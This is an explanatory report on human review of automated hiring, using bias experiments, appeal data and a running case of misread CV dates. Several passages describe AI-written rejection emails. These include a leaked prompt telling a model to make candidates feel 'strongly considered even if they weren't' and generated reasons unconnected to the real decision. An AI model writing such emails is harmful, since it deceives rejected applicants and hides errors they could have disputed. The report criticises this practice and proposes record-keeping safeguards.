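For the badly paid jobs, participants went along with the severe bias about 85% of the time.

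Some of this agreement would have happened anyway. Without advice, participants favoured white candidates in 49 choices out of 100, so advice severely biased towards those candidates could have changed at most 51, and it changed about 41. The participants could see every CV and were free to ignore the advice, which meets much of the British test of human involvement, though they had not been trained.

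Having a low opinion of the software did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the advice was severely biased against them. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, choices moved by only 4% on average when the severe bias matched a common stereotype, such as white men for well-paid jobs, but by 49% when it ran against the stereotype. They may have resisted the stereotypical bias because they recognised it, and missed the opposite bias because they weren't expecting it.

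Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This sorting task measures how quickly someone links a racial group with high or low status. These participants made choices that fitted the stereotypes about 13% less often than those who had not taken the test first. This is limited support for bias training, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. The test also changed how people matched race to jobs without clearly making them less inclined to follow the software.

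The experiment also didn't test whether people correct the software when its advice is clearly wrong, which matters for appeals. The four main candidates were equally good, and the software never recommended the unqualified one, so following the advice never meant choosing someone worse. The payroll recruiter faced a similar choice between the 50th and 51st applicants, but in Ines's case the software misread her dates. A person who defers to the software on a close call might still notice an error like that.

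She might also miss it. In 345 of the original 2,300 rounds (15%), participants picked the man whose CV was for another job. Wilson and colleagues treated this as a sign of inattention and dropped those rounds.

### Professionals who overruled good and bad advice alike

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's research centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed exercise. Each professional in the hiring half saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair, and earned money according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved.

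Some decided alone. Others got grades from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers explicitly warned those who got the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed everyone who had a model how it weighed each characteristic.

Unlike the Washington participants, these professionals relied mostly on their own judgment. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. But they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. The advice still had some effect. Professionals deciding without it slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with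 the discriminatory one.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission group that published a summary, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support that. They give less support to the idea that people use software selectively to back up their own prejudices, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with a model as without one.

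It is unclear why one group followed the software so closely and the other so little. The professionals chose between short tables of facts and could see the model's reasons, while the Washington participants had full CVs, four minutes and a recommendation with no explanation. Any of these differences could matter. People did not reliably separate good advice from bad in either experiment, and in interviews afterwards the European professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

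### When recruiters improved on the software

Records from ordinary recruiting are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The portal's recruiters look for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, a model has first recommended 100 candidates to them, whom they can examine or skip before doing their own search.

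The researchers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, much like New York City's impact ratio. If the recruiters had just contacted the people at the top of the model's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.79 when they chose from the list themselves, 0.81 when they skipped the list and only searched, and 0.85 overall when they looked at the list and then searched as well. The ratio also rose with the attention candidates got, and was lowest among those who only appeared on a recruiter's screen and highest among those the recruiter contacted.

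The recruiters can't simply have been balancing the numbers, because the search results hid names, photographs and sex. Perhaps they valued things in a CV that the model had learned to underrate. But the recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, often by how hard the job looked, so the vacancies with and without it differed in other ways. They were also looking for people to add to a list, whereas a reviewer handling an appeal has to undo a rejection and may feel differently about it.

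Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran a randomised test of whether software helps recruiters choose. They advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an interview with an AI. Some recruiters then saw only each applicant's CV and an automatic score for it. Others also saw a report on the AI interview, with ratings for each skill. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

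The difference could be anywhere from about one to 34 percentage points, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the interviewer. Still, recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker CV scores, so they were willing to go against one piece of software when they had new evidence, though that evidence also came from software. They rarely opened the recording or transcript behind the report, and they may have been deferring to a better score rather than judging for themselves.

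Deferring to the software therefore improves reviewers' decisions when it is right more often than they are. But Ines needs a reviewer who will overrule it in her case.

### Seeing the grade before, after or never

A reviewer who starts with Ines's grade report reads that she has three years of experience, then opens her CV, perhaps looking for confirmation. A reviewer who starts with the CV counts five years, writes that down, and then sees that the software recorded three, an error that is hard to miss.

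In the experiments above, the people who got the software's advice saw it before they decided. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment with the opposite order, though its workers judged images, not applicants. Each worker made a choice, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the choice. This shows when the advice changed a worker's mind. When advice comes first and the person agrees with it, nobody can tell whether it persuaded her or she would have made the same choice anyway. If an employer had its reviewers decide first, its records would show whether one of them kept changing "interview" to "reject" after seeing the software's grade.

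Reviewers in Colorado have to see the grade at some point during the review, but the right, as described, doesn't require them to look at it first.

Some reviewers, such as the hiring managers in the experiment by Aka and colleagues, never see the software's opinion. This is hard to arrange for an appeal, because even if the employer hides Ines's grade, the reviewer knows that she is reading a rejected application. To hide that too, the employer could mix the 95 appealed applications in the earlier example with 20 that the recruiter had shortlisted, and ask for a view on all 115. At five minutes each, the extra 20 would take an hour and 40 minutes. They would also help the employer judge how harsh the reviewer is. If she turns down most of the shortlisted applicants, her rejection of Ines is weaker evidence that Ines is unsuitable.

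Whether any of this improves reviews is mostly a guess for now. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, warns that a score can anchor reviewers or push them towards confirming it. It calls for experiments that randomly vary what reviewers see. One group would work alone, a second would see a prediction, a third would see a prediction with the evidence for it, and a fourth would use a system that sometimes declines to predict or asks for more information. The researchers would record how long reviewers took, how many errors they corrected and how serious the errors were.

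### How often does an appeal change the result?

Figures on appeals against automated rejections would answer the question more directly. The closest evidence in hiring comes from employers, who told the British regulator that rejected candidates rarely objected, but many of those candidates may not have known that they could.

Better figures are available for American health insurance, though it is a different field. Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run insurance for mostly older people, often require approval before a treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed.

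These figures show that few people may appeal even when many appeals succeed, so silence from rejected people is poor evidence that the decisions were sound. They don't mean that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because people appeal when they think they have a good case and often send documents that the insurer had not seen.

Employers could not reverse rejections at the rate insurers do. If 12% of the 950 rejected payroll applicants appealed and 82% of them won, the employer would have to give about 93 people places on a shortlist of 50. Unlike an insurer, which can approve every treatment that meets its criteria, an employer with one job cannot hire every qualified applicant. It would therefore be fairer to judge an employer's reviews by how many errors they find than by how many rejections they reverse.

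A low rate of corrections may mean that the software makes few errors or that reviewers miss them. An employer could find out which by planting errors in 20 old applications and mixing them with the real review requests. It could, for example, delete a certificate or two years of experience from the software's record of an applicant. If reviewers catch 18 of the 20 errors, the low rate elsewhere suggests that the software makes few errors, but if they catch only four, the right to a review gives applicants little protection.

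### The case against the human reviewer

There is also plenty of evidence that recruiters are biased without recommendation software. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 American experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which CVs with typically white names got 50% more calls from employers than the same CVs with typically Black names. By contrast, the Washington participants chose evenly when they had no advice, which may reflect real progress or may only mean that people behave well in a study.

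Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared professional recruiters with a commercial AI tool. Both independently scored the same 1,019 interviews, in which applicants for three real technology jobs in the United States had recorded answers to questions. A year later the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. The share of women would also have been over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the AI's scores.

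The recruiters' scores had faults that a rejected applicant could never detect. Both the scores and their accuracy varied with the time of day. A recruiter who liked an applicant's first answer tended to like the rest. Recruiters also gave applicants similar scores, which made strong and weak applicants harder to tell apart.

However, whether applicants get a job elsewhere depends on what other employers thought of them, and doesn't show how well they would do the job. Many large employers use the same AI tool. If the other employers used it too, the tool's scores may partly have predicted its own later decisions.

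*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms by Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. This is a fair argument against a right to review. But those managers were relying on hunches about whom to hire, whereas a reviewer who corrects Ines's dates can check them against a document.

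In the largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that was hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,884 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got an offer, which is 12% more than the 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

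Applicants did not seem to mind the AI, and 78% of those given a choice chose it. Applicants assigned to it reported sex discrimination about half as often (3.30% against 5.98%). In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive, and attribute much of the benefit to consistency, since the AI covered the same topics with everyone while adapting to their answers.

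Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

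Human recruiters assessed every interview and made every decision in this experiment, so its results don't prove that software chooses better than people, although employers sometimes cite such results as proof. Recruiters had also conducted the human interviews they scored, but not the AI ones. Some of the improvement might therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which would be an argument for sending appeals to someone who had no part in the rejection. The company also hired anyone who was good enough, with no fixed number of offers. If an employer has only 50 places, a better interview can change who gets them but not how many people are hired.

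Software isn't always consistent either, as the tests of CV scoring showed. Roy and colleagues advise employers to run a small pilot for each kind of job before relying on a language model. Even perfect consistency has a drawback when many employers buy the same tool. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that people who applied to several employers using one vendor were more likely to be rejected everywhere than if the employers had decided independently. Of those who made four applications, 10% were rejected all four times.

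Suppose four recruiters each have an independent one-in-five chance of misreading Ines's dates. All four would misread them about once in 625 cases. If all four employers use the same tool and it can't read her date format, it will misread her dates at every one of them. Human reviewers may be worse than the software on average and still be worth having, because different reviewers make different mistakes.

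### What a review would need

The evidence is better for some features of a review than for others.

| Feature | Support so far | Still untested in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer examines the application closely | Moderate: field records from Jobindex, not randomised | Whether she would catch a factual error |
| She gets information beyond the CV and its score | Moderate: one small randomised test | Whether a rejected applicant's own statement helps as much as an interview report |
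| She has authority to overrule the software | Weak on its own: professionals used it against good and bad advice alike | Whether clear rules on when to overrule would help |
| She has had training about bias | Weak: one short test, taken minutes beforehand | Whether it makes her less deferential, or lasts |
| She forms a view before seeing the grade | None in hiring, though the reasoning is good | Whether she corrects more errors |
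| She works without AI, as Colorado requires | None | Whether a tool that only pointed out disputed facts would help her |

The employer could settle some of this with its own appeals by randomly showing half of its reviewers the grade first and the other half the CV first, then comparing how many errors each half corrected. It would need about 200 reviews in each half to tell a correction rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence. At 95 requests per vacancy, the payroll employer would need four or five vacancies to collect them. A vendor whose customers reject millions of applicants could collect them much faster.

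## Personalised rejection emails: what they do to trust and accountability

A reviewer can correct Ines's dates only if she asks for a review, and whether she asks depends largely on her rejection email. Until recently, an employer with 950 people to turn down practically had to send them all the same few lines. A language model can now write each of them a different email within minutes, even if nobody has opened their application. The email can mention their last job, praise something in their CV and suggest what to learn next.

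### Four emails about one rejection

Suppose the facts of Ines's case stay as they were: the software misread her dates and gave her a C, and nobody read her application. The employer could send her any of these emails:

| Email | Text | What Ines would probably believe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal | "Thank you for applying. After careful consideration, we have decided not to take your application further." | She can't tell who decided, though the wording suggests a person |
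| Inserted details | "Dear Ines, we enjoyed reading about your payroll work at Marsh & Dale. Other candidates were a closer match." | Someone read her CV |
| AI-written feedback | "Your payroll work is a clear strength, but we were looking for more experience of pension schemes." | Someone who knows payroll compared her with the others and found a gap |
| Adverse-outcome notice | "Software ranked your application below the 50 that our recruiter read. Reply to this email if you would like a person to review it." | Software kept her off the shortlist and nobody has considered her yet |

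Researchers have tested reasons, tone and disclosure separately, so the right-hand column is partly a judgement.

The standard refusal's claim of careful consideration is slightly misleading, since nobody considered Ines carefully, but most applicants have seen it too often to rely on it. The inserted details are more misleading, because a reference to someone's last job used to show that the writer had read the application, but software can copy the employer's name from a form. The AI-written feedback is the most convincing because it contains a judgement, which Ines would assume a person had made.

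Some vendors advertise this effect. CloudApper, which sells recruiting software, promises a rejection email that "feels like someone actually reviewed the resume". It says candidates will know the message is automated "only if it feels generic." One of its sample emails, for people turned down after a final interview, says "The decision was not easy," which the software could send whether or not it was true.

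Good's *Company accidentally leaves hilariously tone deaf AI prompt in person's job-rejection email* reproduces a Reddit screenshot of an email in which the sender had apparently left the instructions to a language model. The instructions were to write a warm but generic refusal with no specific reasons, and included the line "Make the candidate feel like they were strongly considered even if they weren't." The poster had hidden the company's name, and some readers thought the email was a spoof. Even if it was, the instruction is similar to what CloudApper advertises.

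### What a reason does to a rejected applicant

Employers were sending vague rejections long before they had language models. Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021), in *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, cite a 1988 analysis of rejection letters in which 74% greeted the applicant personally, 91% included a friendly statement such as thanks for applying, and 38% referred to the quality of the other applicants. Rejected applicants surveyed for *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) complained about the same vagueness. One said that impersonal template emails from "do not reply" addresses had damaged their opinion of the employers.

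A newer experiment tested whether a reason helps when an AI makes the decision. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, in *Rejected by an AI?*, published in November 2025, asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine applying to be a senior marketing manager. They were to imagine an unpleasant process, with interview questions that felt too personal, followed by a rejection. Half read that an AI had interviewed them and chosen who went through, and half that a human recruiter had. Within each half, some received a rejection with no reason. The others read that the successful candidates had at least 15 years' experience in the field, as well as senior management and industry experience. Everyone then rated the employer from 1 to 5:

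| Average rating | AI, no reason | AI, reason | Human, no reason | Human, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Treatment of the applicant | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Willingness to recommend the employer | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Giving a reason raised the AI's ratings by 0.32 to 0.52 points and the human recruiter's by 0.05 to 0.20. An AI that gave a reason was rated about as highly as a human recruiter who gave none. But every average was below the middle of the scale, so the reason made people less unhappy without making them think the employer had been fair.

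The reason also described only the successful candidates. Respondents learned nothing about their own applications and could not check what they read. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a plausible reason, and a false one might have had the same effect.

It is less clear that people care who made the decision. Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler surveyed nearly 250 people who were accepted or rejected in an online job application exercise, according to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*. The researchers attributed the decision to an algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm, and this did not seem to change how fair people thought it was. The AI may have mattered more to the Austrians because they were imagining a bad interview with a machine, whereas the people in this exercise had gone through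 an application.

The reason given for a rejection can also affect whether people apply again. Bapna and colleagues worked with a temporary staffing company in India that had rejected thousands of applicants in 2020. Each applicant got one of three text messages, chosen at random. One said the selected candidates were "closer matches", another said they were "better qualified", and the third gave no reason. Among the women, 10.8% of those who got the "closer matches" message applied for another job within two months, compared with 6.7% for "better qualified" and 7.3% for no reason. Men's rates were between 12.0% and 12.9% whichever message they got. With about 475 women in each group, the higher rate amounts to some 15 to 20 extra applicants, so the result is worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

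The company chose the reasons in its rejection emails at random. One woman was told that other applicants were closer matches, though nothing in her application had prompted that message. It apparently encouraged her to apply again, but her response is not evidence that the reason was true.

Encouragement on its own may do less. In *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, Bohnet, Chai and colleagues studied 1,386 people whom an Australian public employer had rejected after a final interview in 2018 and 2019. One group heard nothing more. A second got an email several days later saying that fewer than one in five applicants had got that far and encouraging them to try again. A third got the email and then a phone call from someone in human resources, who pointed out suitable vacancies and told the women that the organisation wanted more women in senior roles.

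After six months, about 40% of the women who had heard nothing had applied for another senior job. The email alone did not significantly raise this rate, but 52% of the women who also got a call had applied. Men's rate fell from 59.5% to 50.9% with the email alone. The call helped women, perhaps because of what the caller told them or because someone had taken the trouble to phone. A language model can reproduce the praise at almost no cost, but an automated email can't show that anyone spent time on the applicant.

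The praise was also true, because everyone in the experiment had reached the final round. By contrast, the payroll employer could not honestly tell Ines that she had come close.

Making a rejection seem more human can also harm applicants. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) summarises an experiment by Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier, who compared reactions to rejection by a person and by an algorithm. People felt about equally bad at first, but those rejected by a person brooded more and blamed themselves more, each by about half a standard deviation. They more often concluded that their application was weak, whereas the others tended to think that they had not matched some impersonal criterion. If an email makes Ines believe that a recruiter read her CV and judged it weak, she may blame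 herself even though no person assessed it.

The effect on complaints is harder to assess because Malin and colleagues, Bapna and colleagues and Bohnet and colleagues measured attitudes or new applications, not whether people disputed the decision. Yet whether people dispute decisions matters most for accountability. An employer might regard fewer complaints as a sign that its feedback works. But if the feedback persuades Ines that she needs more experience of pension schemes, she has no reason to mention her dates, and the employer loses its best chance of finding the error.

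### Admitting to AI, and getting caught

Employers may lose trust by being open about their use of AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording did not prevent the loss, even when it mentioned that a person had reviewed the AI's work. But trust fell further if someone else revealed the use of AI.

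*The transparency dilemma* also reports in its abstract that the penalty for disclosure does not depend on whether it is voluntary or mandatory. So an employer may lose some of Ines's trust even if it tells her about its software because Colorado's law requires it.

These findings do not clearly favour openness. Suppose an applicant's trust in an employer falls by 15 points if the employer tells her it used AI, and by 30 if she finds out some other way. Saying nothing then loses less trust on average as long as fewer than half of applicants find out. Very few rejected applicants ever will, so an employer that considered only its reputation with each applicant would keep quiet.

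But applicants talk to one another. If each of the 950 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering how the employer wrote her email, there is about a 61% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.999^950). That person can post the email online, as the Reddit user did, and thousands of people who never applied will see it.

Applicants may also already have little trust in the process. Survale's *Manifest the Human-in-the-Loop Mantra* (2026), from a company that surveys job candidates for employers, reports that most candidates believed AI had screened them out within minutes or hours. An adverse-outcome notice mostly confirms what such candidates already suspect. Even so, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust whether or not people already knew about the AI.

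The loss of trust varies between readers. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) summarises earlier research that found trust fell less among people with positive attitudes to AI. It also warns that readers may assume a person wrote a text, then think worse of it when they learn that AI did.

Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, gave 192 Hungarian employees the same imaginary performance review and varied only what they were told about how the manager had produced it. The employees rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether they would correct the mistake it described. The average was 6.02 among those told that the manager had written the review, 5.56 when the manager had written it and used AI to polish it, 5.18 when AI had written it and the manager had approved it, and 4.43 when AI had written it and the manager had made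 no changes.

These people were imagining a boss they would see again, so they had more reason than a rejected applicant to care about the relationship. Only 64% could correctly say afterwards how the manager had produced the review. Still, the result suggests that Ines might ignore good advice if she knew AI had written it.

Useful content may make up for some of this. Job seekers in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) rated openly AI-generated feedback as fairer than their previous recruitment experiences, largely because it was clear and they could act on it. Judging by the reported correlations, the study had only about 20 participants, and they were comparing a new system with their memories of being turned down.

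Offering a review may also help. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which people reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. This supports using the adverse-outcome notice rather than just stating that software made the decision, provided someone actually does the review.

An employer could also disclose the wrong thing. "We used AI to help write this email" would be true of the AI-written feedback, but Ines would probably infer that a person had made the decision and used AI only for the wording. Whether anyone read her application matters much more to her than who wrote the email.

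### Holding the email for a day

Some recruiting advice recommends delaying the rejection email. *The 0.4-second slap* (2026), published by the American job site College Recruiter, describes an imaginary candidate called Marcus, who spends two hours tailoring his CV and is rejected less than half a second after submitting it. The article recommends that employers hold every automated rejection for 24 to 48 hours. If Marcus hears the next afternoon, according to the article, he will think that someone or some process took the time to review his profile.

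There is a reasonable case for delaying rejection emails as a courtesy. An instant refusal can feel like an insult even when the decision is right, and few people want one at two in the morning. Waiting a day does most applicants little harm. It also gives the employer time to catch a faulty rule before 950 people receive rejections, and College Recruiter suggests that recruiters spot-check the rejections before sending them.

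The site denies that the delay is deceptive and calls it a way of mirroring the pace of human deliberation. But by its own account, the delay works because Marcus believes his application got more attention than it did, which makes him less likely to ask for a review. The delay also removes the kind of timing clue that helped Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday.

One way to tell courtesy from deception is to ask whether the delay would still serve its purpose if the applicant knew about it. The employer could write, "Our software made this decision yesterday at 2 p.m. We send these emails the next morning, after a recruiter has checked for errors." Marcus would still be spared an instant refusal, and the employer would still have time to find a faulty rule. But a delay meant only to make him think a person had deliberated would no longer work.

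The recruiter's check has to happen, of course, and a spot check would not mean that a person had considered Marcus.

College Recruiter offers no experiment showing that a delay improves applicants' opinions. Survale's figures are weak evidence for delaying rejections, because they compare rejected candidates with people who still hope to get the job, most of whom will eventually be rejected too. Of candidates rejected after applying, 30% said they would never deal with the employer again, against 6% of those still waiting to hear. Among those rejected after an interview, the figure was 29%, so contact with a person did not make candidates noticeably more forgiving, though interviewed candidates had also put more into the application.

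Some in the industry prefer not to delay rejections. SHRM's guidance on turning candidates down advises employers to tell people quickly once it is clear that they do not fit. A recruiting consultant it quotes considers a standard email sufficient for anyone who gets no further than the application. Speed can also help candidates correct errors. If Ines hears on Monday that the software recorded three years, she might get it corrected before the recruiter draws up the shortlist, but by Wednesday it may be too late.

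For some applicants, never reaching a person is a bigger problem than being rejected quickly. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people in 2024, ten of them unemployed. One called the modern job search "soul-crushing" and said employers could push a button to filter people out, and "You're gone in a second". She added that many blind applicants never get the chance to reach a person.

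Others explained why that mattered to them. A woman with limited sight thought that software passed her over for jobs involving visual materials before she could explain how she does things differently. Another worried about questions on whether applicants drive. She said a person reading her application might call her for an interview anyway, but software would screen her out. A third wondered what obstacles he would meet as an employee if applying was already this difficult.

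The interviewees inferred that software had rejected them, but a recruiter may have rejected some of them. With an adverse-outcome notice, they would have known which. A two-day delay would have made the rejections feel less abrupt, but it would not have given the woman who doesn't drive a chance to explain how she would get to work.

College Recruiter also proposes a "Human Appeal" link, which could help Ines by letting candidates leave a recruiter a two-minute voice note. However, it recommends the link for people who score highly apart from one red flag. Ines, with her C, would not get it, even though misread dates would produce a low score.

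Survale's advice raises a similar problem. It recommends that employers, whether or not they use AI screening, keep telling candidates that humans make the final hiring decisions. That would be true of the payroll employer's hires, but Ines would read it as being about her own rejection. Survale's author concedes that the message would probably not make much difference in the near term.

### When the feedback played no part in the decision

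Privacy International's test raised doubts about whether a tool can explain its own scores. Personalised feedback adds another difficulty, because the program that writes it may be separate from the one that scored the application and may never have received the score.

CloudApper says its software draws on the CV, the stage the candidate reached and managers' comments "when available". Ines has no comments because no manager looked at her application. A language model given only her CV and the job description could still find a difference between them, such as a mention of pension schemes that is missing from her CV, and write a fluent sentence about it.

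The sentence could be accurate about Ines and still not be the reason for her rejection. Suppose that 30 of the 50 shortlisted applicants and 570 of the 950 rejected applicants had no experience of pension schemes. That is 60% of each group, so the missing experience did not separate the two groups. Ines might spend months on a pensions course, apply again and get another C because the software still misreads her dates.

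An employer can run this comparison on any reason it plans to send. If 10% of the shortlisted applicants lacked the experience and 60% of those not shortlisted did, the lack of experience might have played a part, though this wouldn't prove that it did in Ines's case. If the percentages are equal, that is a strong sign that the feedback is wrong.

Another product, from the vendor TalentAdore, ties the rejection message more closely to the decision. Vainio's help page for it, *AI-generated Personalized Feedback for Rejected Applicants*, explains that recruiters first rate an applicant's skills and record an overall impression. The AI then writes a message based on those ratings, which the recruiter can edit, regenerate or schedule for later. If the recruiter rated Ines honestly before deciding, the feedback would have a real basis.

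But the help page also tells recruiters to check that they have completed an applicant's evaluation if the feedback isn't available. A recruiter who has already declined someone might therefore fill in the ratings just to get the AI to write the email. Those ratings would look like the reasons for the decision, even though they came after it. The employer can also instruct the AI on tone, and regenerating the message may change which weakness it emphasises without changing the decision.

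It then becomes hard to hold anyone responsible for a false reason. The recruiter may never have seen the email, the screening tool's vendor did not write it, and the writing tool's vendor did not reject the applicant. If Ines replies that she has run a pension scheme, a member of staff may check this, find that she is right and explain that the job has gone to someone else, without anyone looking at the three years that lowered her grade.

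### Records that connect the email to the decision

The employer can avoid most of this by keeping a record of each decision and writing the email from that record. For Ines it would need the following:

| Record | What it would contain | What it would prevent or reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Grade C, ranked 312th, only the top 50 read, with the tool's version and the time | A reason based on pension schemes |
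| Facts taken from the application | Three years of payroll work | The misread dates, once Ines sees them |
| Who opened the application, and for how long | Nobody | "We enjoyed reading about your payroll work" |
| The reason, entered before anyone writes the email | Below the recruiter's reading limit | A better-sounding reason added later |
| The email itself | The text as sent, the template or instructions to the AI, any edits, and the time of sending | Where a false sentence came from, and any deliberate delay |

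The most useful safeguard is to give the language model the decision record but not the CV or the advert, so that it can't add details from them, such as pension schemes, to the email. The employer could also require every reason in the email to match an entry in the record, and have the software block phrases such as "after careful consideration" when the log has no record of anyone opening the application. These checks are easier than explaining a complex model because they compare a sentence with a stored fact.

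Recruiting software may already hold much of this information. Employers are less likely to have kept the instructions they gave to a language model, though these can matter a lot. If the Reddit email was genuine, its instructions showed that the sender wanted people to feel considered whether or not anyone had considered them. No applicant could have learned this from the finished message.

Records can be unreliable too. A recruiter who declines 900 people at once may attach the same reason to all of them, and a log that shows an application open for four seconds proves very little. Even when the record is accurate, a language model might turn "three years recorded, five requested" into "limited payroll experience", which gives Ines nothing specific to dispute.

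An employer could check its rejection emails against its records by taking 20 emails and asking someone who hasn't seen them to write down the reasons for each rejection from the records alone. Comparing those reasons with the ones in the emails would take an hour or two. If an email gives a reason that the person could not find in the records, the employer should be able to say where the reason came from, and should correct the email if it can't.

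## What job seekers prefer: an experiment with 1,919 people

An honest rejection email would tell Ines that software kept her off the shortlist and that she could ask for a person to reconsider her. In mid-2026, Wang and colleagues measured how much the option of human review matters to job seekers, compared with more accurate software or having a person decide in the first place. Their participants were 1,919 job seekers in the United States.

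### Eight choices between two hiring systems

Each participant read descriptions of two hiring systems side by side and chose the one they would rather be evaluated by. They did this eight times, with new systems each time. Every description covered the same six features:

| Feature | What a participant might read |
|---|---|
| Who decides | AI decides alone; or AI screens applicants first, then a human decides; or AI suggests and a human decides |
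| Error rate | The system wrongly rejects about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants |
| Explanation | None, or a "meaningful explanation" |
| Opt-out | A human option from the start, available or not |
| Appeal | Human re-review after a rejection, available or not |
| Bias audit | An independent audit, available or not |

In one pair, the AI in System A decided alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a human decided after seeing the AI's suggestions and applicants got an explanation, but the error rate was 30%. The two systems were otherwise the same. If someone picks B, we can't tell from that choice alone whether the human or the explanation persuaded them.

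The researchers got round this by setting each feature at random, independently of the others, and collecting many choices. The participants judged 30,704 descriptions in total, about half of which offered an appeal. Because chance alone decided which ones did, that half had almost the same mix of error rates, explanations and other features as the half without. Participants chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without one. The gap of 15.6 percentage points, or 0.156, is therefore the effect of the appeal. Researchers call this design a *conjoint experiment*, and it gives a comparable figure for every feature:

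| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of choice |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

If the effects are additive, System B gains 0.287 for involving a human and 0.128 for giving an explanation, and loses 0.285 for its extra errors. The net gain is 0.13, so about 63% of participants would choose System B even though it wrongly rejects three times as many qualified people.

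Most participants shared the average preference for a human, with about 77% choosing systems that included one more often than systems where AI decided alone. Three-quarters of participants said an AI had evaluated them before, and they preferred a human about as strongly as the others did.

The payroll employer has AI screen applications first and a human decide among those that pass, but for Ines the result was the same as if AI had decided alone. Participants valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which the AI only makes suggestions and a person also sees the applications it would reject. The difference was 0.030, and it didn't grow as errors became more common. It should have grown if participants were considering who would catch a wrongful rejection. Perhaps many of them read "human decides" without asking which applicants the human would decide about. If so, an employer could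 win most of the approval that comes with human involvement without anyone looking at the applicants its AI rejects.

The bias audit's low score also needs careful interpretation. Participants were choosing a system for themselves, but an audit protects groups, whose members may not know they need the protection.

### Correcting errors or showing respect

Wang and colleagues designed the experiment to find out why people value procedures, a question psychologists have debated since the 1970s. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want control over the outcome. On that view, people value an appeal because it may reverse a mistake. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that procedures also show people where they stand with those in authority. Someone who gets a hearing learns that her case matters, and she may value that even if the decision stays the same.

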